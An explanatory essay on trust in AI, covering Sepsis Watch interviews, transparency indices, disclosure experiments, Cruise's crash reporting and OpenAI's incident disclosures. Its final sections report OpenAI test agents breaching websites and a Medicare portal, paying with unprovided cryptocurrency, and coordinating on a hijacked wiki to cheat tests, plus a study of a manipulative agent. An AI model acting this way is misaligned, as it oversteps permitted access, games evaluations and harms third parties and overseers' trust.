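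The evidence from Duke is better, because two groups there formed different opinions of the same model, Sepsis Watch. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight rapid response nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019. The nurses thought the model was very accurate and preferred it to earlier tools. The doctors trusted it less, and said that it missed important cases and raised false alarms. Since both groups used the same model, its overall accuracy can't explain the difference.

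Nurses and doctors judged the alarm differently partly because they saw different evidence. Nurses watched the whole list of patients, received data on the programme's success and sometimes later cared for patients whom the alarm had flagged. Doctors mostly heard about patients they had already examined. If they already suspected sepsis, they learned nothing from a correct alert, and a false one wasted their time. The alarm was less useful to doctors, so they could reasonably think less of it than nurses did. Several doctors thought it would help trainees or smaller hospitals more.

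Whether doctors welcomed the calls depended partly on how well the calls fit into their work and on their relations with the nurses. Doctors found the calls disruptive but said they were more likely to ignore a pop-up than a person. Some worried at first that the calls were connected with malpractice suits, and nurses found it hard to press a doctor they didn't know. When doctors asked why the model had raised an alarm, nurses could not tell them. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, told Wired that she had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm" (*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*). Working relations improved with time, which made the calls easier but did not make the alarm more accurate.

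These interviews are not enough to rank the three influences. Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped develop Sepsis Watch, and three of those four were nurses, which may explain some of the nurses' enthusiasm. Sandhu and colleagues were also from the institution that built Sepsis Watch.

A larger interview study includes developers, though it concerns tools that infer mental health from phones and wearable devices. For *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, Rai, Hurley and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, 20 clinicians, 20 adolescents and 20 of their caregivers in 2023. Six developers and seven clinicians wanted evidence of accuracy and validation. But eight clinicians, and only one developer, said they would trust an output more if it agreed with other sources they trusted, such as a respected colleague or an established diagnostic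 manual. A developer who offers only test results may therefore leave out the agreement with other sources that some clinicians look for.

Rai and colleagues call agreement with people's existing beliefs a dominant factor in trust, but their counts are less decisive. Of the 80 participants, 17 mentioned agreement with their own beliefs and experience, 22 mentioned agreement with trusted sources, and 19 mentioned evidence of accuracy. The participants were mostly discussing how such tools might be used in future, so their answers may not predict what they would do with a real one.

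Trusting a sepsis alarm because it agrees with doctors would be dangerous. A model that reacts to doctors' orders will match their judgment nearly every time, but it won't flag the patients they have overlooked. The doctor at Duke who noticed the link with blood cultures rightly thought less of the alarm.

Several of his colleagues said they would trust Sepsis Watch more if they heard about cases of sepsis that they had missed and it had caught. These cases would give each doctor local proof from her own patients, but the hospital would also have to send her the cases that she caught and the alarm missed. Otherwise her trust would rise whether or not the alarm was reliable.

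## Transparency: what disclosure does to trust

Duke was open with its staff about how accurate Sepsis Watch was but could not explain the system's individual alerts. People use the word "transparency" both for being open about a system's accuracy and for explaining its individual outputs, and often recommend it as a way to build trust without saying which they mean.

### Four kinds of transparency

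At the lending bank, transparency could mean any of four things:

- **Documentation** describes the product: what it is for, how its makers tested it, where it fails and what changed in the latest version. The bank's buyer needs this most.
- **An explanation** covers a single output, such as the facts that lowered one applicant's score. The loan officer sees it while she decides.
- **Disclosure of AI use** tells people that AI played a part in something. A letter might inform the applicant that software assessed her application, without saying whether the software is any good.
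- **Openness about development** covers how the model maker built its model, including the training data, the people who labelled it and the computing power.

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from the research institute Stanford HAI, warns against assuming that companies that release open models are also transparent. Stanford HAI calls a model "open" if anyone can download its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and a company "transparent" if it reveals a lot about its practices.

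### The argument from transparency to trust

The usual argument that transparency raises trust has four premises: a company releases information, and its audience receives and understands it, believes it, and finds it reassuring.

If any premise fails, trust may stay the same or fall. Even if all four hold, people may come to trust a bad system, because they can find information about it reassuring. For their trust to be well founded, a fifth premise must hold, that the information reassures people only when the system deserves it. Advocates of transparency seldom state this premise, and much of the evidence counts against it.

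### What developers release

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures whether companies release information at all. A foundation model is a large model that other companies build products on, like the one inside the lending product. The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on the flagship models they had in May 2025.

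The index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. 34 cover how the model is made, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents, with help from an AI agent that often found things they had missed. Two researchers then scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could reply afterward, which raised their scores by about ten points on average.

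| Company | Score | Published the model's weights | Wrote its own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | No | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | No | No |
| Google | 41 | No | Yes |
| Amazon | 39 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | 35 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Yes | No |
| Meta | 31 | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | Yes | No |
| Mistral | 18 | No | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | No | No |
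| xAI | 14 | No | No |

The paper also gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only the figures in the table produce its average of 40.69.

The average score was 58 in 2024, but the two editions used different questions. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter. They also added four companies, all of which scored below average. Some companies stopped answering questions they had answered before, which is better evidence of a decline. For example, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power in 2024, but neither did so in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of those contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%.

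Companies reveal least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data. Google told them that figures on computing power could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. Companies evidently have a choice despite these industry-wide pressures, since IBM scored every point for disclosing how it built its model, while Midjourney and Mistral scored none.

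Customers may influence that choice. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business wants to know more about the model it builds on because it takes on that model's risks. This is plausible but still a guess, since there are only four such companies and one of them scored 39.

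For the lending bank, the details matter more than the total. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a buyer can't tell how much of a high score came from memorization. Six companies had no published system for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it harder for a customer to know when its experience with a model is out of date.

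The index scores how much a company discloses, not how good its model is. A company earns the point for publishing its risk tests whether the results are good or bad. Scores also depend partly on effort, since companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others averaged 25. A bank could use the index to find out which suppliers will answer questions, but it would still have to judge the answers.

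### How much information people can use

In most products, it is hard to test whether people understand the information disclosed to them, because few people read the documents. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, avoided this problem by putting the information next to people's grades, which they wanted to see.

Kizilcec studied 103 students in an online course who had submitted essays for other students to mark. An algorithm adjusted the marks to correct for harsh or lenient graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned each student to one of three versions of the results page. The first gave only the grade and its source, the student's peers. The second added a short paragraph explaining that a statistical procedure had adjusted the marks for bias and accuracy. The third also showed the raw marks and the adjustments. Students then rated the grading on a scale from 0 to 6.

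| What students saw | Average trust, grade about as expected | Average trust, grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and method | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, method and raw marks | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Disappointed students trusted the grading much less than satisfied ones, except when they read about the method without seeing the marks. Kizilcec concludes that transparency works best in moderation and matters mainly to people whose expectations the system has disappointed.

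The evidence for this popular conclusion is thin. Each of the six groups had about 17 people. The amount of information had no significant effect on trust when averaged over satisfied and disappointed students. About two fifths of the narrowing of the gap from the first row to the second comes from lower trust among satisfied students. One of the four questions in the trust score was about how well students understood the grading, so an explanation could raise the score without making anyone more willing to rely on the system.

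If the pattern is real, it is a problem for the argument for transparency. The helpful paragraph mentioned an "expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few students could have assessed. They could check the raw marks themselves, but disappointed students who saw those marks had the lowest trust of all. Kizilcec suggests that the marks either confused them or drew their attention back to a result that looked unfair. In either case, the claim that the procedure was fair seems to have reassured students, and the course could have made the same claim about a bad algorithm.

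Understanding how a system works may also matter less to people than designers assume. Karg, Jäger and Asprion (2026), in *Trust in AI Revisited*, surveyed 97 employees of a Swiss bank about ChatGPT. Once the researchers allowed for other influences, employees who thought its algorithms suitable and comprehensible trusted it no more than those who did not (a standardised effect of 0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.19). Their general tendency to trust technology (0.34) and their view of the developers' purposes (0.30) were better predictors. An earlier survey of 105 students had also found that views of the algorithms had no significant effect. But the bank did not use ChatGPT for work, so these employees had little reason to care how it reached its answers, whereas a loan officer who has to defend a refusal might care a great deal. The researchers' statistical model also did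 not fit the data well.

### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

An explanation of an AI system's output is supposed to help people decide when to follow it. Many studies have found that people make better decisions with such explanations than they do working alone, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) identifies a flaw in this evidence. In nearly all the studies the paper reviewed, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that led people to agree with it more often would have improved their results. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with AI help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so leaving the people out would have produced the most accurate decisions.

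Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that people would gain nothing by just agreeing with it but could gain by noticing its mistakes. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Others also saw explanations, which for the reviews meant highlighting the words that had influenced the AI most.

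People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve the results further. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

They would not cancel out at the lending bank. Suppose the product recommends 100 loans and 85 of the borrowers would repay. Without explanations, the officer approves 80% of the recommendations, good and bad alike. With explanations, she finds the product more convincing and approves 90%. On average, she makes 8.5 more good loans, which earn 8.5 units, and 1.5 more bad ones, which lose 13.5. The explanations cost the bank five units, although most of the extra loans were good.

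This happens because highlighting the evidence for an answer amounts to arguing for it. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, a reader who sees only the praise highlighted may stop there. In a pilot study with 150 people, Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for the opposite answer. This made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but overall they did slightly worse than people who saw one side. The researchers then highlighted both sides only when the AI was unsure. That seemed to move people's agreement in the right direction, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate.

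A supplier should measure separately how often officers accept right and wrong recommendations, which it can do with old loans whose outcomes it knows. An explanation is useful if it widens the gap between those two rates. A supplier that measured only overall acceptance would count the explanation screen as a success.

### The penalty for admitting to AI use

In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) consistently found that people trust someone less if that person admits to using AI (University of Arizona, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*).

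Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to lower perceived legitimacy, meaning that people doubt whether using AI was a proper way to do the job. This is a judgement about the person more than the work. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a separate experiment. Readers trusted a text's quality equally whether or not its author had used AI, but they saw authors who had used AI as less qualified and less hard-working. The paper also notes that the loss of trust in Schilke and Reimann's experiments was smaller among people who liked AI or thought it accurate.

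Researchers have found similar losses in journalism. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments, published in 2022, in which people believed news less when they thought AI had written it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) discusses another study, in which the label "AI-generated" made both true and false headlines seem less accurate, whether a person or an AI had written them. The researchers who ran that study thought readers took the label to mean that no human had supervised the work. If so, the headlines seemed less accurate partly because readers misunderstood the label.

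Prajod and colleagues tested whether a longer label would help. They showed 40 people short political and lifestyle articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Some articles had no label, and others had a one-line label, such as a statement that an AI tool had largely generated the article. The rest had a detailed label with a list of the tasks AI had done, an assurance that humans had reviewed the article, and an address for reporting errors.

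Readers trusted articles with the one-line label about as much as unlabelled ones. Only the detailed label lowered their trust and made them less willing to subscribe. Yet about two thirds of participants said they preferred it. The study is small, and its labels differed in content as well as length. For the lightly edited articles, the short label mentioned only "an extra layer" of editing, while the detailed one mentioned AI's help with structure, language and fact-checking, so readers may have reacted to AI's larger role rather than to the longer label. The outlet was also fictional, and readers could not check its promise of human review.

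The same study also measured how often readers checked an article's source, which is a more useful measure than trust. Readers could spend a token to see the source, and believed they had only a few tokens. They checked least often without a label, more often with the one-line label and most often with the detailed one. In interviews, participants said interest in the topic was their main reason for checking, ahead of trust. But the researchers varied the labels, so the labels probably caused at least part of the increase. With the one-line label, readers checked more without trusting less, which is close to what an honest publisher should want.

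### Where disclosure does less harm

Disclosure does not always lower trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that disclosure had both positive and negative effects in advertising, and that the evidence that it lowers trust comes from American, Dutch and British samples. People in countries with different attitudes to AI may react differently.

The clearest counter-evidence comes from an experiment cited in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), which used summaries of research papers that disclosed different amounts of AI involvement. Readers found the summaries clearest when they were written by a human and edited by an AI, and rated those written entirely by AI lowest for quality and trust. When there was no disclosure, readers speculated about where the text had come from. Disclosure settled the question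 and raised trustworthiness.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they compare disclosure with different things. Admitting AI use looks bad beside work that everyone assumes to be human, but it can look good beside work that readers already suspect. If 50 out of 100 authors use AI and 30 of them admit it, then 20 of the 70 authors who say nothing have used it. A reader who knows these figures should think there is a 29% chance that any silent author has used AI, so the 50 who wrote everything themselves fall under the same suspicion. As more people come to expect AI everywhere, silence should protect an author less, and the penalty for disclosure may shrink. Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether this will happen.

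### Information that people can assess

The philosopher Onora O'Neill criticised the enthusiasm for transparency in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, *A Question of Trust*. She argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that transparency removes only secrecy. People who know that everything they write will become public may write more evasively. Publishing large amounts of information can also leave the public more confused, unless people can sort and assess it. People place trust better when they can check what someone tells them, by asking questions or by relying on others who can.

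The premise about belief is troublesome for the reason O'Neill gives. A dishonest supplier can write a 60-page document too, so the document is useful only if the bank can test some of its claims. For example, the bank can use its own records to check a claim that the product is right for 85% of salaried applicants in a certain income range, but it can't check a statement that the supplier takes fairness seriously.

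Not every member of the audience needs to be able to assess everything. Most applicants could not evaluate a training dataset, but an auditor could do it for them if the company gives the auditor access. The applicants then have to trust the auditor, who may be easier to judge. IBM was the only company in the transparency index that gave outside bodies such as auditors access to its training data.

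Liao and Sundar's *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) approaches the same problem from the designer's side. Its model, MATCH, describes how a system communicates its trustworthiness to users. The design gives users cues to the system's real qualities through the content the system generates, what it reveals about itself and how it interacts with them. Users then judge these cues, sometimes by careful thought and sometimes by a rule of thumb, such as that a system that explains itself must be competent. They can misjudge how far to trust the system if a cue doesn't match the quality, or if they read too much into the cue.

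They recommend looking for cues that are warranted and expensive. A warranted cue reflects how trustworthy the system really is, an idea close to Jacovi and Miller's warranted trust. An expensive cue is one that the maker of an untrustworthy system would find hard to fake. For example, a good result on a bank's own old loan records is an expensive cue, but a paragraph about a fair statistical procedure is not.

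If an explanation screen shows the factors that determined an applicant's score, a competent loan officer may spot that the product has misread the applicant's income. She learns little about the product if a separate program writes a plausible explanation afterwards. Users can't tell these two kinds of explanation apart, so the developer has to test whether the explanations change when the factors behind the score change.

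### When trust ought to fall

When a system is worse than people think, disclosure should lower their trust in it, and a disclosure method that doesn't is not working. Developers may decide to keep quiet because they lose trust by disclosing, but that would make sense only if their aim were to have as much trust as possible.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an experiment in which disclosure rightly lowered trust in an AI agent. About 480 people interacted with the agent, which used manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden incentive. Half of them saw an interface that exposed the tactics. These people changed their beliefs less and rated the agent's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 in the other group, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations.

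Disclosing the agent's incentive after the conversation did not fully undo the effect of the manipulation. The researchers told everyone at the end, but people who had seen the warnings during the conversation still rated the agent's advice lower than those who learned only afterwards. Both groups also came away with less trust in AI in general, so one manipulative product can harm developers who had nothing to do with it.

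Secrecy also carries a risk for the company that chooses it. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* reports that Schilke and Reimann's findings suggest people lose even more trust when others expose their AI use than when they disclose it themselves. Let *d* be the trust a company loses by disclosing, *e* the trust it loses if someone exposes it, and *q* the chance of exposure. Keeping quiet costs less trust on average only if

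*q* < *d* / *e*.

If disclosure lowers trust by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 25, secrecy loses more trust on average once the chance of exposure passes 40%. The chance could easily be higher than that for a bank where hundreds of employees know about the software and a regulator may ask about it. It probably would not be for a freelance writer who used a chatbot for one paragraph, so this argument doesn't give everyone a reason to be honest. Even when secrecy preserves more trust, that trust depends on people not knowing something they would consider relevant.

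People are sometimes wrong to lose trust. If the lending product makes fewer errors than the officers did, for example, applicants are wrong to trust the bank less for using it. The bank can correct this only by giving them better evidence to judge by. In one study that Prajod and colleagues cite, readers thought articles labelled as AI-generated were less trustworthy, even though they rated them as accurate and fair. Listing the articles' sources, which readers can look up, reduced the effect.

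If a letter tells an applicant only that AI helped assess her, she has a reason to worry but nothing to check. If it also lists the income and debts the software used, she may notice that one of the debts isn't hers.

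## Integrity: keeping to principles that others accept

An applicant who finds someone else's debt in her file can tell the bank, but she depends on the bank to correct the record, even when nobody would notice a failure to do so. She is relying on the bank's integrity, its adherence to principles that she accepts. People mostly learn about an organisation's integrity when keeping to a principle goes against its interests.

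### What sets integrity apart

Integrity is different from honesty, goodwill, obedience to the law and consistency. A software firm that openly tells customers it will sell their data to the highest bidder is honest, but customers who object to the sale won't credit it with integrity. Goodwill can work against integrity. If a supplier is fond of a lending bank and gives it figures that a rival bank shared in confidence, the lending bank benefits but also learns that the supplier breaks confidences. A supplier can also act with integrity towards a customer it dislikes, for example by reporting every fault on the day it finds it.

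A firm can obey the law and still give its customers reason to trust it less. For example, a firm that has always warned customers before an update may stop when its lawyer points out that no contract requires it, even though some customers planned around the warnings. Consistency does not guarantee integrity either. A supplier can consistently follow a practice its customers would not accept, such as holding back bad news every year until after the renewal date.

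Integrity has no agreed definition, and Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, find all these ideas in the literature on it. For AI developers, they define it as "doing what is morally right, even when not legally required". Their examples are disclosing training data, documenting quality checks and keeping records that an auditor can follow. They think the law is too weak a guide because regulators struggle to enforce rules about work they can't see, such as how a company builds a closed language model.

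### Whose principles count

People can disagree about whether an organisation has integrity because they accept different principles. A bank's shareholders may want it never to make loans that lose money on average. Applicants may care more that it treats similar people alike and hears their side before refusing them. If the bank keeps only the first principle, its shareholders may think it has integrity while these applicants think it lacks it.

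Amugongo and colleagues would start from human rights, which many cultures support, though they accept that rights don't settle every new question about AI. They add ideas from Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. On this view, to earn trust, a developer has to agree with the people affected on the system's purpose, its data and what counts as success, and then answer to a committee that represents them. It isn't enough for the developer to prove that it kept principles it wrote itself. For a system that advises on antibiotics, patients, doctors and pharmacists would together weigh quick treatment against the danger of resistant bacteria.

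This would stop a company from choosing only principles that it finds easy to keep. But the antibiotics case is imagined, so it isn't evidence that the process produces trust. Committee members may also disagree. A patient in pain may want antibiotics today, while a pharmacist wants doctors to prescribe fewer. Whichever principle the committee adopts, the developer will have to keep to it when dealing with someone who never accepted it. The developer can at least tell that person what the committee decided and why.

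Amugongo and colleagues share Ryan's worry that calling a system trustworthy can hide the responsibility of the people who made it. They also cite a study in which people judged chatbots by their integrity and competence, much as they judge humans. But a chatbot or a lending product can't keep a promise when breaking it would be advantageous, so only the people responsible for these systems can have integrity.

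### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), offers an unusually clear example of the difference between a product's failure and its maker's. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. That was a failure of ability, and Cruise later updated the software to correct it.

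What Cruise told people afterwards was a matter of integrity. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated this for the company, interviewing 88 employees and contractors and reviewing more than 200,000 documents. Dan Luu, who writes about software, published notes on the firm's report that are detailed enough to follow events almost hour by hour.

Shortly before 1 a.m., Cruise issued a statement that the other driver had caused the accident. The law firm found that the staff involved did not yet know about the dragging. At 3:45 an engineer described it in a chat channel with 77 people. Three hours later, the chief executive and the head of communications discussed changing the statement or giving journalists the full video, and decided to do neither.

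That morning Cruise briefed the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's permits. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some who gave the briefings. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In all three meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. That afternoon the video played properly for the city's police, fire and transport officials, who saw the dragging and asked about it.

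The afternoon meeting makes an innocent explanation more believable, since a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to have shown the police the video several times. Cruise also sent the full video to NHTSA that day. But within an hour, it sent NHTSA a written report that left out the dragging. The report due after ten days also left it out, because nobody had told the paralegal who submitted the report to add it. When Forbes asked about the dragging on 5 October, Cruise declined to comment and stood by its first statement.

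Much of this may have been confusion rather than deceit. For a regulator, though, confusion is almost as bad, because an official who has to find the most important fact herself by watching a video can't rely on the company's reports.

### What the silence cost

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise then stopped all its driving in the United States. Fortune (2024) reports that GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 employees.

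Cruise's fines totaled about $2.1 million, much less than the cost of taking every car off the road. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that the California Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500. Cruise had offered $75,000 when it faced a possible $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024). NHTSA fined it $1.5 million, the radio station KSFO reports, and a criminal case added $500,000.

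Cruise published the law firm's report, which blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead them. Yet in November 2024, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The two don't flatly contradict each other, because the law firm's conclusion rested mainly on the attempts to play the video, while the charge rested on the written report given to NHTSA. But anyone who read only the law firm's report would have thought better of Cruise than the later admission allows. Cruise had chosen and hired the investigators, and they did not interview the regulators.

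Publishing the report took some courage, since it quoted an employee's message that "our 'leaders have failed us'". Publishing it also helped Cruise, because prosecutors listed the publication among their reasons for agreeing not to take the company to trial if it met their conditions for three years.

Luu thinks the conduct that the law firm condemned is normal at technology companies, and probably more open than that of most large ones. If so, Cruise's leaders may have kept to the principles of their own industry, where a company corrects errors that hurt it and answers questions when asked. But road-safety regulators expect a company to volunteer every relevant fact about an injury, and Cruise had to meet that standard because it needed a permit from them.

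GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so lost trust was at most part of the reason.

### Waymo's record

Much of that competition came from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo publishes crash data that anyone can download. Outsiders can compare these data with the crash reports that NHTSA requires and makes public, so Waymo can't easily leave out a serious crash. But in 2022 Waymo went to court to keep parts of its California permit application confidential, including details of how it handles emergencies, and won.

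Waymo's cars have had failures too. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 times that they had illegally passed a stopped school bus, some of them after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined, and in December it issued a recall, which for software means a formal notice to the regulator and another update. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said it had contacted NHTSA the same day.

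Waymo promptly told its regulator about the child, while Cruise left the dragging out of two reports, and Waymo still has its permits. Integrity may not be the only reason for the difference. The child's injuries were minor, so Waymo had less to lose by reporting them. It could not have hidden the school bus incidents, because the buses carry cameras. It had also seen a competitor lose its permits for saying too little, which would give even an unprincipled company a reason to call the regulator. The bus incidents are a better test of Waymo's principles because it had a choice, and it put its own judgement of the risk above that of the people responsible for the children.

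### OpenAI's reports on its own agents

Companies that test AI agents face a similar choice about what to tell outsiders, often when no regulator expects a report. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into parts of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, during an internal test. In early September the news agency Reuters reported that other OpenAI agents had taken over a little-used German wiki and used it to swap tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI confirmed this only after the story appeared. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees told Reuters they had known about the takeover for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but that denial does not address whether executives had.

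In an explanation quoted by SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said it had long treated misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, as a research question to be covered in research publications. SiliconANGLE also reports that a wiki moderator noticed the agents' pages in June and began deleting them. The moderator had never agreed to OpenAI's principle, whatever its merits for the company's own researchers.

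No US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The EU's AI Act may have required it to. The European Commission confirmed it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer. OpenAI may have obeyed every law that applied to it and still failed to inform people who had good reason to ask.

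On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports, and it kept adding to them. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), it had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The four most recently published cases all dated from June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, an agent took hospital data from a government website that had refused it access. In another, an agent paid for something with cryptocurrency that its testers had not given it. Both agents' written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical or allowed, but both went ahead.

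A person who did this would lack integrity, but in the agents' case, the people at OpenAI who set up the scoring are the ones who can answer for it. An automated grader had marked some of the answers obtained from the hospital data as correct. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes more of it likely. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation.

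### The Medicare portal

One incident involved an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got around the portal's restrictions and retrieved unpublished files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and messages that the government later gave to parliament.

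| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it |
| 24 September | The government's announcement becomes public in Australia |

For up to 54 of the 83 days before the email, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. This reflects on its ability to monitor its agents, and it had to search billions of test and training runs to find the incident. The government hadn't noticed either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would also look into why.

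The remaining 29 days or more reflect on OpenAI's integrity, because it knew and the Australians did not. IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was sensible, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. It also sent its message to a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody read it for about 36 hours.

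The email was reasonably frank. It described what the agent had been able to read, offered evidence and a briefing, and, unlike Cruise's reports, included the most embarrassing fact. The government then took over a week to tell the prime minister's office. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, though he and the prime minister both condemned the conduct. The small impact doesn't help OpenAI's case much, because an early warning would have caused the company little more than embarrassment.

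### False claims about AI products

OpenAI and Cruise said too little about their failures, but other companies have advertised successes they never had. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, took action against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent tests had found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, little better than a coin toss. The FTC had earlier acted against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" but, according to the FTC, had never tested whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

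A detector that is right 53% of the time shows a lack of ability, which is not an integrity problem if the seller discloses it. Advertising its accuracy without evidence is a separate fault. Under US law, a company should have evidence for this kind of factual claim when it makes it, so an untested claim can be unlawful even if it later turns out to be true. A bank can apply the same rule to its suppliers by asking for the test behind an accuracy figure and checking whether the supplier ran it before advertising the figure.

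A supplier may be dishonest even if no regulator has punished it. The FTC can investigate only a small share of advertisers, and it often acts after customers have paid. A penalty of $193,000 may also be less than the supplier earns from a false claim.

### How outsiders can tell integrity from publicity

Critics of the industry suspect that its ethics statements are publicity too. Amugongo and colleagues use the common term "ethics washing" for adopting principles to look legitimate without changing what the company does. One way to assess the charge is to ask what a company would have to do to break its statement. Cruise's stated goal was to "responsibly deploy" its cars, and almost anything short of a disaster fits that. OpenAI's policy forbidding retaliation against employees who raise concerns is more definite, because an employee who suffers retaliation can show that the company broke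 it. But the policy doesn't commit OpenAI to telling the public what those concerns are.

Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, and OpenAI decides which cases are complex and which to publish. If it publishes a case two months after finding it, outsiders can't tell whether it missed its target or had classed the case as complex. If an outside body classified the cases, people could tell when OpenAI had missed a target, which would make its commitment more credible.

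Keeping a promise is better evidence of integrity when an unprincipled company would have broken it. In the earlier example about secrecy, a company that cares only about its reputation keeps quiet when the chance of exposure is below 40%. Suppose half of companies disclose on principle and the other half do whatever preserves more trust. When the chance of exposure is 10%, only the principled half disclose, so outsiders can tell that a company that discloses is principled. When the chance is 60%, every company discloses, so outsiders can't tell which ones are principled.

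By this test, OpenAI's confirmation of the wiki incident is almost no evidence of integrity, because Reuters had already published the story. Its silence in the weeks before, when exposure may have seemed unlikely, is evidence against its integrity. Its report on the cryptocurrency payment is stronger evidence in its favor, since outsiders might never have traced the payment to OpenAI. But by October journalists and governments were searching for such cases, so even a company with no principles might have published first.

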